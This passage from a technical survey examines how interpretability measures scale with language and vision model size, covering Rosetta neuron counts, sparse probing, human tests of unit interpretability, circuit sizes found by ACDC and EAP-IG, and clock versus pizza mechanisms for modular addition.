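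There is still a limit to how many features can have such small overlaps. In the toy networks it was about m²/2, far more than m, and features beyond this number overlapped more. Liu and colleagues also found that parameters grow as about m^2.52 in the Chinchilla models. Putting these results together with the earlier assumptions gives very different exponents for the feature count:

| Assumption | Exponent against parameters |
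|---|---|
| Every skill takes the same number of parameters, and each skill counts as one feature | 1 |
| The count is limited to about m²/2 | 0.79 |
| Each neuron has room for a fixed number of features | 0.60 |
| There is one feature per dimension of the width | 0.40 |
| Models of every width represent all the features in the data | 0 |

Theories with growing and constant feature counts both predict a power law, so the loss curve can't be used to tell which is right. Similarly, different theories of blood vessels and muscles all lead to Kleiber's 3/4 exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how the loss falls with the amount of training data without counting features. They use how quickly the correlation between tokens in text fades with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the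 next token. Their predictions closely match the results of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on two datasets.

### Dictionaries for a whole model family

Direct measurements at several model sizes would be more informative than another fit to the loss. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders that Google has released for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which span a 100-fold range of sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

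Dictionary sizes alone don't show how the number of features scales with model size. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active, for most people who want to find features, and its examples of that size come from the smallest model. To estimate a scaling exponent, a researcher would have to choose a relative depth, a number of active latents and a target error, then find how many latents each model needs to reach that error.

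The announcement lists three dictionary sizes for this purpose: about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. Three points are just enough to estimate the coefficient, exponent and constant in a law like the one for GPT-4, leaving none to check the fit. The five model sizes are also fewer than the eight suggested earlier, which raises the multiplier for a 95% prediction interval to about 3.2. The training method includes a term meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. This term may make the latents more useful, but it would also prevent direct comparison with the results for GPT-4. Counting neurons avoids the choice of dictionary, but neurons, like latents, are not the same as features.

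## How shared and selective neurons change with model size

Counting the neurons that behave like neurons in other, separately trained networks is more informative than counting all of a network's neurons, because the network's design fixes the total regardless of what it learns. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found such shared neurons in vision models with different designs and training tasks, and named them Rosetta neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for shared neurons in language models that differed only in their random seed.

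In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues reported that the number of Rosetta neurons follows a sublinear power law in model size. This is the closest known counterpart to an allometric law inside a neural network.

### Finding the same neuron in two models

The researchers ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two language models of similar size and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron. They then correlated each neuron in one model with each neuron in the other, and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. Suppose neuron A in the first model correlates best with neuron B in the second, at 0.8, but B correlates best with neuron C in the first model, at 0.9. Then A has no partner, and B and C form a pair if B is also C's best match.

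Different models often split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at a token boundary in both models. For vision, they created 50,000 images with an image generator and matched the generator's neurons with those of a model that analyses images.

Each pair of models gives one point on a graph of Rosetta neurons against the average number of neurons in the two models. The results for language and vision are much alike:

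| | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million to 30 billion | 80 million to 5 billion |
| Neurons | 40,000 to 2 million | 40,000 to 600,000 |
| Exponent | about 0.5 to 0.7 | about 0.5 to 0.7 |
| R² | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has 50^0.6, or about 10.5, times as many Rosetta neurons. Their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth (10.5 / 50) of what it was. The measured exponents range from 0.5 to 0.7, so the number of Rosetta neurons could grow by a factor of about 7 to 15.

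For the language models, an exponent of 0.6 against neurons corresponds to roughly 0.41 against parameters, which cover a wider range.

As with the animal data, a high R² is weak evidence here, because the longest curve has six points and several have only three. The similar exponents in language and vision are more persuasive, as are the similar exponents Dravid and colleagues found when they counted only neurons that recur in three families instead of two.

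### Chance matches and training time

A larger model has more neurons, so the matching rule might find more pairs by chance. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can form a pair even if they are only loosely alike. To check for chance matches, the researchers scrambled the order of one model's activations, so that the correlations compared responses to different pieces of text or image. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and their number did not grow systematically with model size. When the researchers relaxed the rule to accept any pair in which each neuron was among the other's few best matches, the number of pairs rose but the exponents stayed in a narrow range.

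Another possible explanation is that the larger models had simply seen more training data. Dravid and colleagues therefore compared two Pythia models with different seeds at each of five sizes, all trained on the same data for the same number of steps:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after 300 billion tokens | Share of neurons after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
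| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent after training is 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.81 based on five points. The data support sublinear growth but do not determine the exponent precisely.

The exponent was 1.11 after 2 billion tokens of training, fell to 0.83 after 21 billion, and settled at about 0.69 after 52 billion. It started high because the two largest sizes had far more matches early in training than they did later. The 410-million-parameter models, for example, had 9,770 after 2 billion tokens. Researchers who studied only undertrained models could therefore conclude that the number of Rosetta neurons grows faster than the network. Fitting children's gentamicin clearance to weight without allowing for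 age leads to a similar error.

This control separates size from training data better than most scaling studies do, but it only covers models up to 410 million parameters, so it does not show how many tokens a 30-billion-parameter model needs before its count stabilizes.

One exception was DINOv3, a family of vision models from 2025, in which the number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with size. Its predecessor, DINOv2, followed the law. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons represent features. The law therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as on size.

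### Deriving the exponent from limited capacity

The paper attributes the sublinear growth to competition between features. A network in superposition performs best when it represents the most important features with dedicated neurons and the rest with shared neurons.

The derivation ranks features by importance, or how much each one helps reduce the loss. The feature at rank r has importance proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score s, which is the variance it contributes to its cleanest neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. A score of 9 means the feature supplies 90% of the neuron's variance.

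The network then chooses the scores that maximize

sum of r^−β × log(1 + s)

while keeping the sum of all the scores below a budget proportional to the number of neurons, N. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, because otherwise the network could gain by shifting some from one feature to another. The value of a little more isolation is r^−β / (1 + s). Setting this equal across features gives

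s = (R / r)^β − 1

where R is the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Features beyond R have no clean neuron and remain in superposition. Adding up the scores shows that the total grows roughly as R^β. Since the total must match a budget proportional to N, R grows as N^(1/β).

A small case with β = 2 shows the effect. Suppose that a neuron counts as a Rosetta neuron when its feature has a score of at least 3:

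| | Smaller network (R = 10) | Larger network (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | 99 | 399 |
| Score of feature 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Score of feature 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Rosetta neurons | 5 | 10 |
| Total isolation used | 145 | 618 |

The larger network needs about four times the budget, and so about four times the neurons, to have twice as many Rosetta neurons. Much of the extra budget goes to making already clean features cleaner.

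Clean neurons match between models because the same feature dominates both neurons. If two neurons each have a score of s for the same feature, and each model mixes in other features in its own way, the correlation between them is s / (1 + s). The correlation is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.09 for a score of 0.1.

### What the derivation assumes

Dravid and colleagues derive the logarithm from a standard model of a noisy signal, and the budget from a limit on the average variance per neuron. The other main premises are assumptions:

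- The network always has more features than neurons, and the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons.
- Importance follows a power law with the same β at every size.
- Separately trained models rank the features in roughly the same order.
- The less important features mix in a different, effectively random way in each model.

The first of these is hard to check without a feature count.

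The researchers also did not measure β independently. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β between 2 and about 1.4, but these values are calculated from the fit and so are not independent evidence for it. In simulations with values of β from 1.5 to 3, the number of matches grew with an exponent close to 1/β each time. Because the researchers built the simulated networks with the isolation scores that the theory predicts, these results show that the matching method can detect the pattern if it exists, but not that real networks allocate their neurons this way.

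The branching-network argument for Kleiber's law derives a single exponent, 3/4, from premises about blood vessels, whereas the theory here can fit any exponent between 0 and 1 with some value of β. An independent estimate of β would make the theory much easier to test. One candidate comes from the quantization hypothesis, in which the usefulness of skills falls with rank as a power of about −1.08 in the Pythia models. If the importance of features fell at the same rate, the number of Rosetta neurons should grow with an exponent of 0.92, well above the measured range. But skills are not the same as features, so the mismatch does not refute either theory.

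A stricter test doesn't require knowing β. According to the derivation, if the number of Rosetta neurons grows as N^b, their average isolation score should grow as N^(1−b). For the Pythia models with different seeds, b is 0.68, so average isolation should grow with an exponent of 0.32. Researchers could estimate average isolation from the correlations between matched neurons.

### Do the shared neurons become more selective?

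The theory also predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest stay mixed or become more mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this divergence the neuron polarization effect and test its direction in several ways.

For language models, they scored how closely the direction in which each neuron pushes the output lines up with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. A selective neuron should line up strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the others. They measured this with excess kurtosis, which is near zero when the scores follow a bell curve and high when a few scores are extreme. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons in the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families but stayed close to zero for the other neurons.

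Vision models have no vocabulary, so the researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to judge the neurons. They gave it the 20 images that activated each neuron most, with maps of where the neuron responded, and had it judge whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the share of Rosetta neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the share of other neurons that passed fell.

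To check the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to compare groups of neurons, but a verdict on any single neuron could easily be wrong. Showing more images lowered the pass rates for both groups, but the gap between them stayed stable.

Part of the rise could be a selection effect. Suppose that Rosetta neurons are the most selective neurons in any model, and that the overall spread of selectivity is the same at every size. They make up 17% of neurons in the small Pythia models and 5% in the larger ones. On a bell curve, the top 17% average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the top 5% average 2.1, so Rosetta neurons would seem to become more selective even if only their share had changed. A selection effect cannot explain the falling pass rate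 among the other vision neurons, which should have risen slightly as more of the selective neurons fell into that group. Comparing the most selective 5% at every size would help separate this effect from a real increase in selectivity.

Rosetta neurons are also important for a model's predictions. Dravid and colleagues switched off about 7% of the neurons in Pythia-160M, the 2,672 that matched neurons in GPT-2. This damaged the predictions far more than switching off the same number of other neurons from the same layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) likewise reports that removing shared neurons from GPT-2 models significantly raises the loss. It also reports that over 80% of such neurons remain shared at later stages of training.

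### A shift towards code and mathematics

If larger models have clean neurons for features further down the ranking, their Rosetta neurons should include more specialized ones. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron and sorted them by type of text. They then divided each type's share of these passages by its share of all the text, so a value of 1 means no preference.

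As the Pythia models grew, the values for code and mathematics rose and those for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen2.5 showed the same shift towards code and mathematics, while other neurons chosen at random showed no consistent trend. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so extra code in the larger models' training data cannot explain the shift. The evidence for mathematics is narrow because all of it comes from one dataset, which makes up 3% of the text.

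One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. The researchers used it to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages and scored the result with F1, which is 1 when a method finds everything it should and nothing else. The neuron scored 0.98. Another JavaScript neuron from the same layer, which has no match in OPT, scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. Asking the whole model to name each function's language also scored 0.98 but took twice as long. The Rosetta neuron's result comes from a single, carefully chosen example, so it doesn't show how selective these neurons usually are.

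Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out attention heads, circuits and features that many neurons represent together, so it does not cover everything that models share. Their measures of selectivity are indirect, and what counts as one feature depends on the level of detail. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the feature is "mammal" and two if each species is a separate feature. They also have not derived the law from how training adjusts a network's weights.

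### Sparse probing in 2023

Three years earlier, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied selectivity by choosing features first and then looking for neurons that represented them. They tested over 100 features, such as whether a text is in French or whether a word is a verb, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They used a sparse probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough for an accurate prediction, the model represents the feature sparsely. If an accurate prediction requires dozens, the feature may be spread over many neurons, or it may combine several narrower features.

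On average, representations became sparser as models grew, but the features behaved differently:

| Type of feature | Change in larger models |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons needed |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change |
| Some very simple features of the text | More neurons needed |

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that two opposing processes occur as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features and can dedicate neurons to them, but they can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the large model, even though each neuron is more specific.

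Single neurons also had less influence in larger models. Switching off a neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The effect shrank 40-fold while the number of neurons grew 43-fold, so the two were almost inversely proportional, but measuring one neuron at each of two sizes is far from enough to establish a scaling law.

The average increase in sparsity may be slightly overstated because the study reported the best layer in each model, which favours larger models, as in Trott's experiment. All the models also came from one family and were trained on the same data.

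### Vision units that did not get easier to understand

A human experiment the same year gave a more discouraging result. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. (A unit here is a neuron or a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image.)

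People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither more parameters nor 400 times as much training data improved their accuracy, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Their accuracy also dropped sharply when the new images activated the unit a little less extremely, so they understood the units less well than the 80% suggests.

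The models covered only a 13-fold range of sizes and differed in design, so the study could have missed a modest effect of size. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with a program that compares images. The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual units. Across 835 models and more than 70 million units, models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

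The human test was flawed, however, because the weakly activating images alone could help participants rule out an answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Participants should have fallen to 50%, but they scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 54% on ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had ranked higher in the original study, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher when scores are measured from these baselines, by 26 points to 23. Small differences between models in the 2023 results are therefore unreliable, which also makes a small effect of size harder to exclude.

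### Can all three results be right?

The 2023 vision study sampled units at random, whereas Dravid and colleagues looked at shared neurons separately. If the shared neurons improve while their share shrinks, the average over all neurons can stay flat or even fall. An example with invented percentages for coherence, meaning the share of neurons that respond to a single feature, makes this clear:

| | Small model | Model with 50 times the neurons |
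|---|---|---|
| Rosetta neurons, as a share of all neurons | 10% | 2.1% |
| Coherent Rosetta neurons | 60% | 90% |
| Coherent neurons among the rest | 30% | 25% |
| Coherent neurons overall | 33% | 26% |

The large model has about 16 times as many coherent Rosetta neurons, but a neuron picked at random from it is less likely to be coherent than one from the small model. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 random units from each model. Given the share of Rosetta neurons in each model, a sample of that size would contain about eight from the small model and two from the large one, too few to show the improvement.

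This explanation is plausible but untested for the 2023 data. Many of those units were channels in older designs, not MLP neurons in transformers, and nobody labelled them as shared or unshared. Repeating the human experiment on shared and unshared neurons at several sizes of one model family, with a corrected baseline, would show whether the explanation is right.

The derivation fits the probing results less well. Probing selects the best neurons for a feature, so it mostly finds the selective end of the population, where Dravid and colleagues also saw an improvement. Clean neurons for programming languages and facts should appear as the cutoff moves down the ranking, and compound words may lie beyond the cutoff in every model tested. But the derivation uses a fixed list of features, each of which can only become cleaner as the network grows. It can't account for a neuron that splits into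 narrower ones, or for simple features that small models represent more sparsely than large ones.

Other studies also disagree. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one paper in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with model capacity. It describes the question as unsettled.

Whether a model's neurons are shared with other models may also be partly independent of whether people can understand its features. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers and asked people to click where each feature would respond in a new image. DINOv3 scored 79.6 and DINOv2 scored 71, where chance is 50, even though DINOv2 follows the law for Rosetta neurons and DINOv3 does not. The best predictor of people's scores was how tightly a feature's response was confined to one part of the image. Accuracy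 on standard vision tasks did not predict them. The only direct comparison of sizes was between two conventionally trained models, and the larger scored 86 while the smaller scored 80.3. But people's verbal descriptions of the features matched the images equally well for both models.

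## How circuits change with model size

A circuit's size is the number of components or connections that carry out one task. If circuit size followed an allometric law, researchers could use small models to estimate how many components or connections they would need to trace in a large one. The estimate could fail if the count doesn't grow regularly with model size, or if the large model does the task by a different procedure, which may not show up in the count.

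### Components in larger models

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the Mary and John problem, they used three short tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They applied their 80% threshold to each task and counted the components in each circuit. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between circuit size and parameter count was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for both the Mary and John problem and verb agreement, and 0.6 for the pronoun task.

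A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. If circuit size across the six Pythia models in this range followed an exact power law with an exponent of 1, it would grow 40-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and its correlation with parameter count would be 1. With an exponent of 0.2, it would only double, but the correlation would still be 0.93.

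The evidence for a trend is also weak. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and only the correlation for the task with years does. Each count is an average over copies of the model saved throughout training, including early copies that could not yet do the task. Tigges and colleagues concede that circuits from that stage generally mean little. Circuit sizes also fluctuated during training, with no clear pattern.

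### Counting connections

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from which the exponent can be estimated. The task is pure copying. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and it has to supply the sixth. The search algorithm, ACDC, goes through the model's connections one by one, replacing each connection's signal with the one from a scrambled version of the text. It drops the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold.

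They found 15 circuits in each of five Pythia models, with these averages:

| Parameters | Possible connections | Connections in the circuit | Share | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 0.25 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 1,406 | 12.3% | 0.29 |
| 410 million | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 0.32 |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 0.52 |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 0.56 |

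Divergence measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero when they match. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of connections in the circuit rises more than fivefold, but their share of the full model's connections falls elevenfold. The larger models' circuits also match their full models less closely, so the counts are not directly comparable across model sizes.

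Makou and colleagues did not fit a power law to these counts, but an ordinary regression on the averages in the table gives an exponent of 0.38 against parameter count (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to 1.4). Pharmacologists test such fits by leaving out one species at a time, and doing the same with models shows that this estimate is fragile. Without the 70-million-parameter model, the exponent is −0.03, so the trend disappears. That model may not belong in the series, because it gets only about half of the answers right. Without the 1-billion-parameter model, the exponent rises to 0.57.

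The 1-billion-parameter model falls below the line because it has only 16 layers of 8 attention heads, while the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 16. The number of possible connections depends on layers and heads, not width, so the bigger model has only an eighth as many. Fitting circuit size against possible connections gives an exponent of 0.47, with an interval from about 0.25 to 0.69, and leaving out the smallest model barely changes it (0.46). Circuit size in this family therefore tracks the number of possible connections more closely than the parameter count. However, the five models have only three distinct numbers of possible connections, about 1,300, 10,000 and 81,000.

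### Thresholds and search methods

ACDC's threshold has a large effect on circuit size, and Makou and colleagues chose it separately for each model. They looked for settings that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, held divergence below 0.5, and gave a circuit within the size range they expected for that model, then picked one by hand. Their own comparisons are still valid because they are between circuits in the same model. But using these circuit sizes to fit a scaling law is a problem, because the expected size helped determine the measured size.

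They also tried the next setting on either side, which makes it possible to compare all five models at one threshold, 0.00063. These counts are for single circuits found with a mixture of common and rare words:

| Parameters | Chosen threshold | Connections at the chosen threshold | Connections at 0.00063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.0016 | 436 | 590 |
| 160 million | 0.00063 | 1,396 | 1,396 |
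| 410 million | 0.00025 | 3,444 | 2,073 |
| 1 billion | 0.0016 | 939 | 1,425 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.00063 | 2,097 | 2,097 |

The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers and heads. The larger model's circuit is 39% smaller at the chosen thresholds, but almost the same size as the smaller model's at the common threshold. For the circuits in this table, the exponent relating circuit size to the number of possible connections is 0.44 with the chosen thresholds and 0.29 with the common one.

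The common threshold isn't clearly the right choice either, since it can leave models with different overall accuracy. The exponent against parameters is also very sensitive to small changes in the settings. It doubles from 0.35 to 0.70 if the two smallest models move one setting towards smaller circuits and the two largest move one setting towards larger circuits. The opposite shift reduces it to about zero.

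The search method can also affect the exponent. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once instead of testing each in turn. Makou and colleagues compared it with ACDC on the copying task. When the two methods' circuits had the same number of connections, EAP-IG's recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. To reach even half of the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC's had, and the multiple was higher in the larger models. If the multiple were 1.5 in the smallest model and 4 in the largest, switching from ACDC to EAP-IG would add about 0.33 to the exponent. This may account for part of the upward trend that Tigges and colleagues found.

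Two gradient-based methods can identify different components as important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with a related method in five models on six tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared on average 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the unit of analysis. When Li and Subramani treated whole attention heads and MLPs as units, a typical example's circuit drew 89% of its components from a set that recurred across examples, compared with 4% when the units were single neurons. They built each example's circuit from a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring units. That is reasonable for measuring overlap but useless for measuring how circuits grow, because a circuit that always takes the top 10% of units scales with the number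 of units with an exponent of 1, whatever the model does.

### Different connections, same work

Makou and colleagues give reason to doubt that a model has exactly one circuit for a task, so even better methods may not agree on the circuit's size. They ran ACDC separately on rare words, common words and ranges in between, with three fresh sets of examples each time. The circuits differed in ways that looked systematic. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections than those for common words.

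These differences had almost no effect on what the circuits did. When the researchers took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one range of word frequency and added them to the core that all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other ranges rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on that range. In the four larger models, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair. The tests detected two mechanisms in these transformers.

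ACDC therefore seems to pick one of many sets of connections that would do the job. The choice becomes more arbitrary as models grow. Two runs on the same range of words had 80% of their combined connections in common in the smallest model but only 39% in the largest. From these overlaps and the average circuit sizes, one can estimate how three different definitions of circuit size would grow:

| Connections counted | 70 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters | Growth |
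|---|---|---|---|
| In one run | 409 | 2,277 | 5.6-fold |
| In both of two runs | about 360 | about 1,270 | 3.5-fold |
| In either of two runs | about 460 | about 3,290 | 7.2-fold |

With more runs, the gap between the last two rows would grow. Clearance doesn't have this problem because it is a single number, regardless of how much each enzyme contributes. The closest equivalent for a circuit would be the size of the smallest set of connections that can perform the task, but no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find that set in a large model.

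But different circuits are not always interchangeable. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, whereas *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varied the form of the task and found that circuits often failed to carry over from one variant to another. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. Scoring every connection for each of the 64 combinations of lengths gave about five families of circuits, such as one for numbers of equal length and one for a longer first number. The model's accuracy could differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on which of the two numbers came first, so the families probably reflect something real. But the number of families depends on how similar circuits must be to be grouped together, ranging from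 one family at a cutoff of 0.4 to 64 at a cutoff near 1.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Developers can also change circuit size on purpose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do the task to a fixed standard. They measured circuit size by counting nonzero weights, a much finer unit than connections between whole attention heads. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

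In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

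The effect of model size on circuits depends on whether size means total weights or nonzero weights. Allowing more nonzero weights while keeping the total fixed improves the model's predictions but makes its circuits larger. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed also improves its predictions, but makes its circuits smaller. Circuit size therefore has a positive scaling exponent for nonzero weights and a negative one for total weights. In ordinary models nearly all weights are nonzero, so the two counts are nearly the same.

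This result also limits any law fitted to ordinary models. A fit to the Pythia family could not predict circuits 16 times smaller in a model of equal ability, because none of the Pythia models had such a constraint. The exception is small for now, because the method is very inefficient and the researchers have not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

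### Does the procedure stay the same?

Extrapolating circuit size makes most sense if small and large models solve the task in the same way. For the problem of Mary and John, the Pythia models largely do. Tigges and colleagues worked out the procedure in the 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much each step mattered in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task, but the others all use name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy suppression heads, which make names already in the text less likely. Copy suppression heads and name movers together accounted for more than 70% of the effect that the researchers measured at the last step.

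The one exception is that the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model does not use duplicate token heads, while the larger models do. Other heads can also detect a repeated name. Induction heads, for example, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

This change would not show up in a law for circuit size, because a difference of a few heads is well within the scatter between models. Heads also change function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover head in layer 4 stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, but the overall procedure stayed stable.

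*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* tests more directly whether mechanisms carry over. It uses the importance of components in a small model to predict which components matter in a larger one, across two model families and six tasks. The predicted circuits often worked and were sometimes more faithful than circuits found by scoring the large model's own components, but the predictions got worse for harder pairs of models. This partial success fits the results for Pythia, where most but not all of the procedure recurs.

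### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known example of two procedures for one task comes from tiny networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many networks placed the numbers evenly around a circle, so each number corresponded to an angle. The researchers described two ways of getting from these angles to the answer.

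The "clock" procedure adds the two angles. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 2 + 4 becomes 60 + 120 = 180 degrees, which is 6. A network has to multiply coordinates to add angles, and attention makes this possible.

The "pizza" procedure uses the midpoint between the two numbers. For 2 + 4, the midpoint lies in the direction of 90 degrees, which is half of 180. For 8 + 10, which also makes 6, it lies at 270 degrees, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network identifies which line the midpoint is on, as though finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires only averages and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons.

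The pizza procedure has a weak spot. For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 12 and 6 or 3 and 9, the midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The scores that the two procedures give to a candidate answer c show the difference:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy, three gave 91%, and the full network gave 100%.

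Zhong and colleagues could push a network towards either procedure by varying how much it relied on learned attention, as opposed to giving every token equal weight. Networks used the pizza procedure when they had little learned attention, and switched abruptly to the clock as it increased. The switch required more learned attention in wider networks, probably because width strengthens the neurons more than it strengthens attention. At some settings, making a network wider could therefore change its procedure from clock to pizza without changing its accuracy. Counting heads and MLPs would hardly reveal the switch, because a one-layer network has few of either and both procedures need them.

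Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons that work with the same circle and studied each group as a whole. They included the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and in both, the inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that pizza midpoints make. They conclude that the clock procedure is possible but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types of network more abstractly. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one.

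The original difference remains under the second view. Zhong and colleagues used a measure that is higher when a network's confidence depends less on the distance between the two numbers. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network, so the two must differ somewhere, even if the first layer has the same geometry. Whether this counts as a change of mechanism depends on how abstractly one describes the mechanism. Anyone who claims that a scaling law holds "as long as the mechanism stays the same" therefore has to choose a level of description first.

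### One mechanism overtakes another

As language models get larger, the clearest change concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers have proposed two explanations for this ability. Induction heads could find a similar earlier example and copy what came next, or other heads could build a function vector, a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model do the task without examples.

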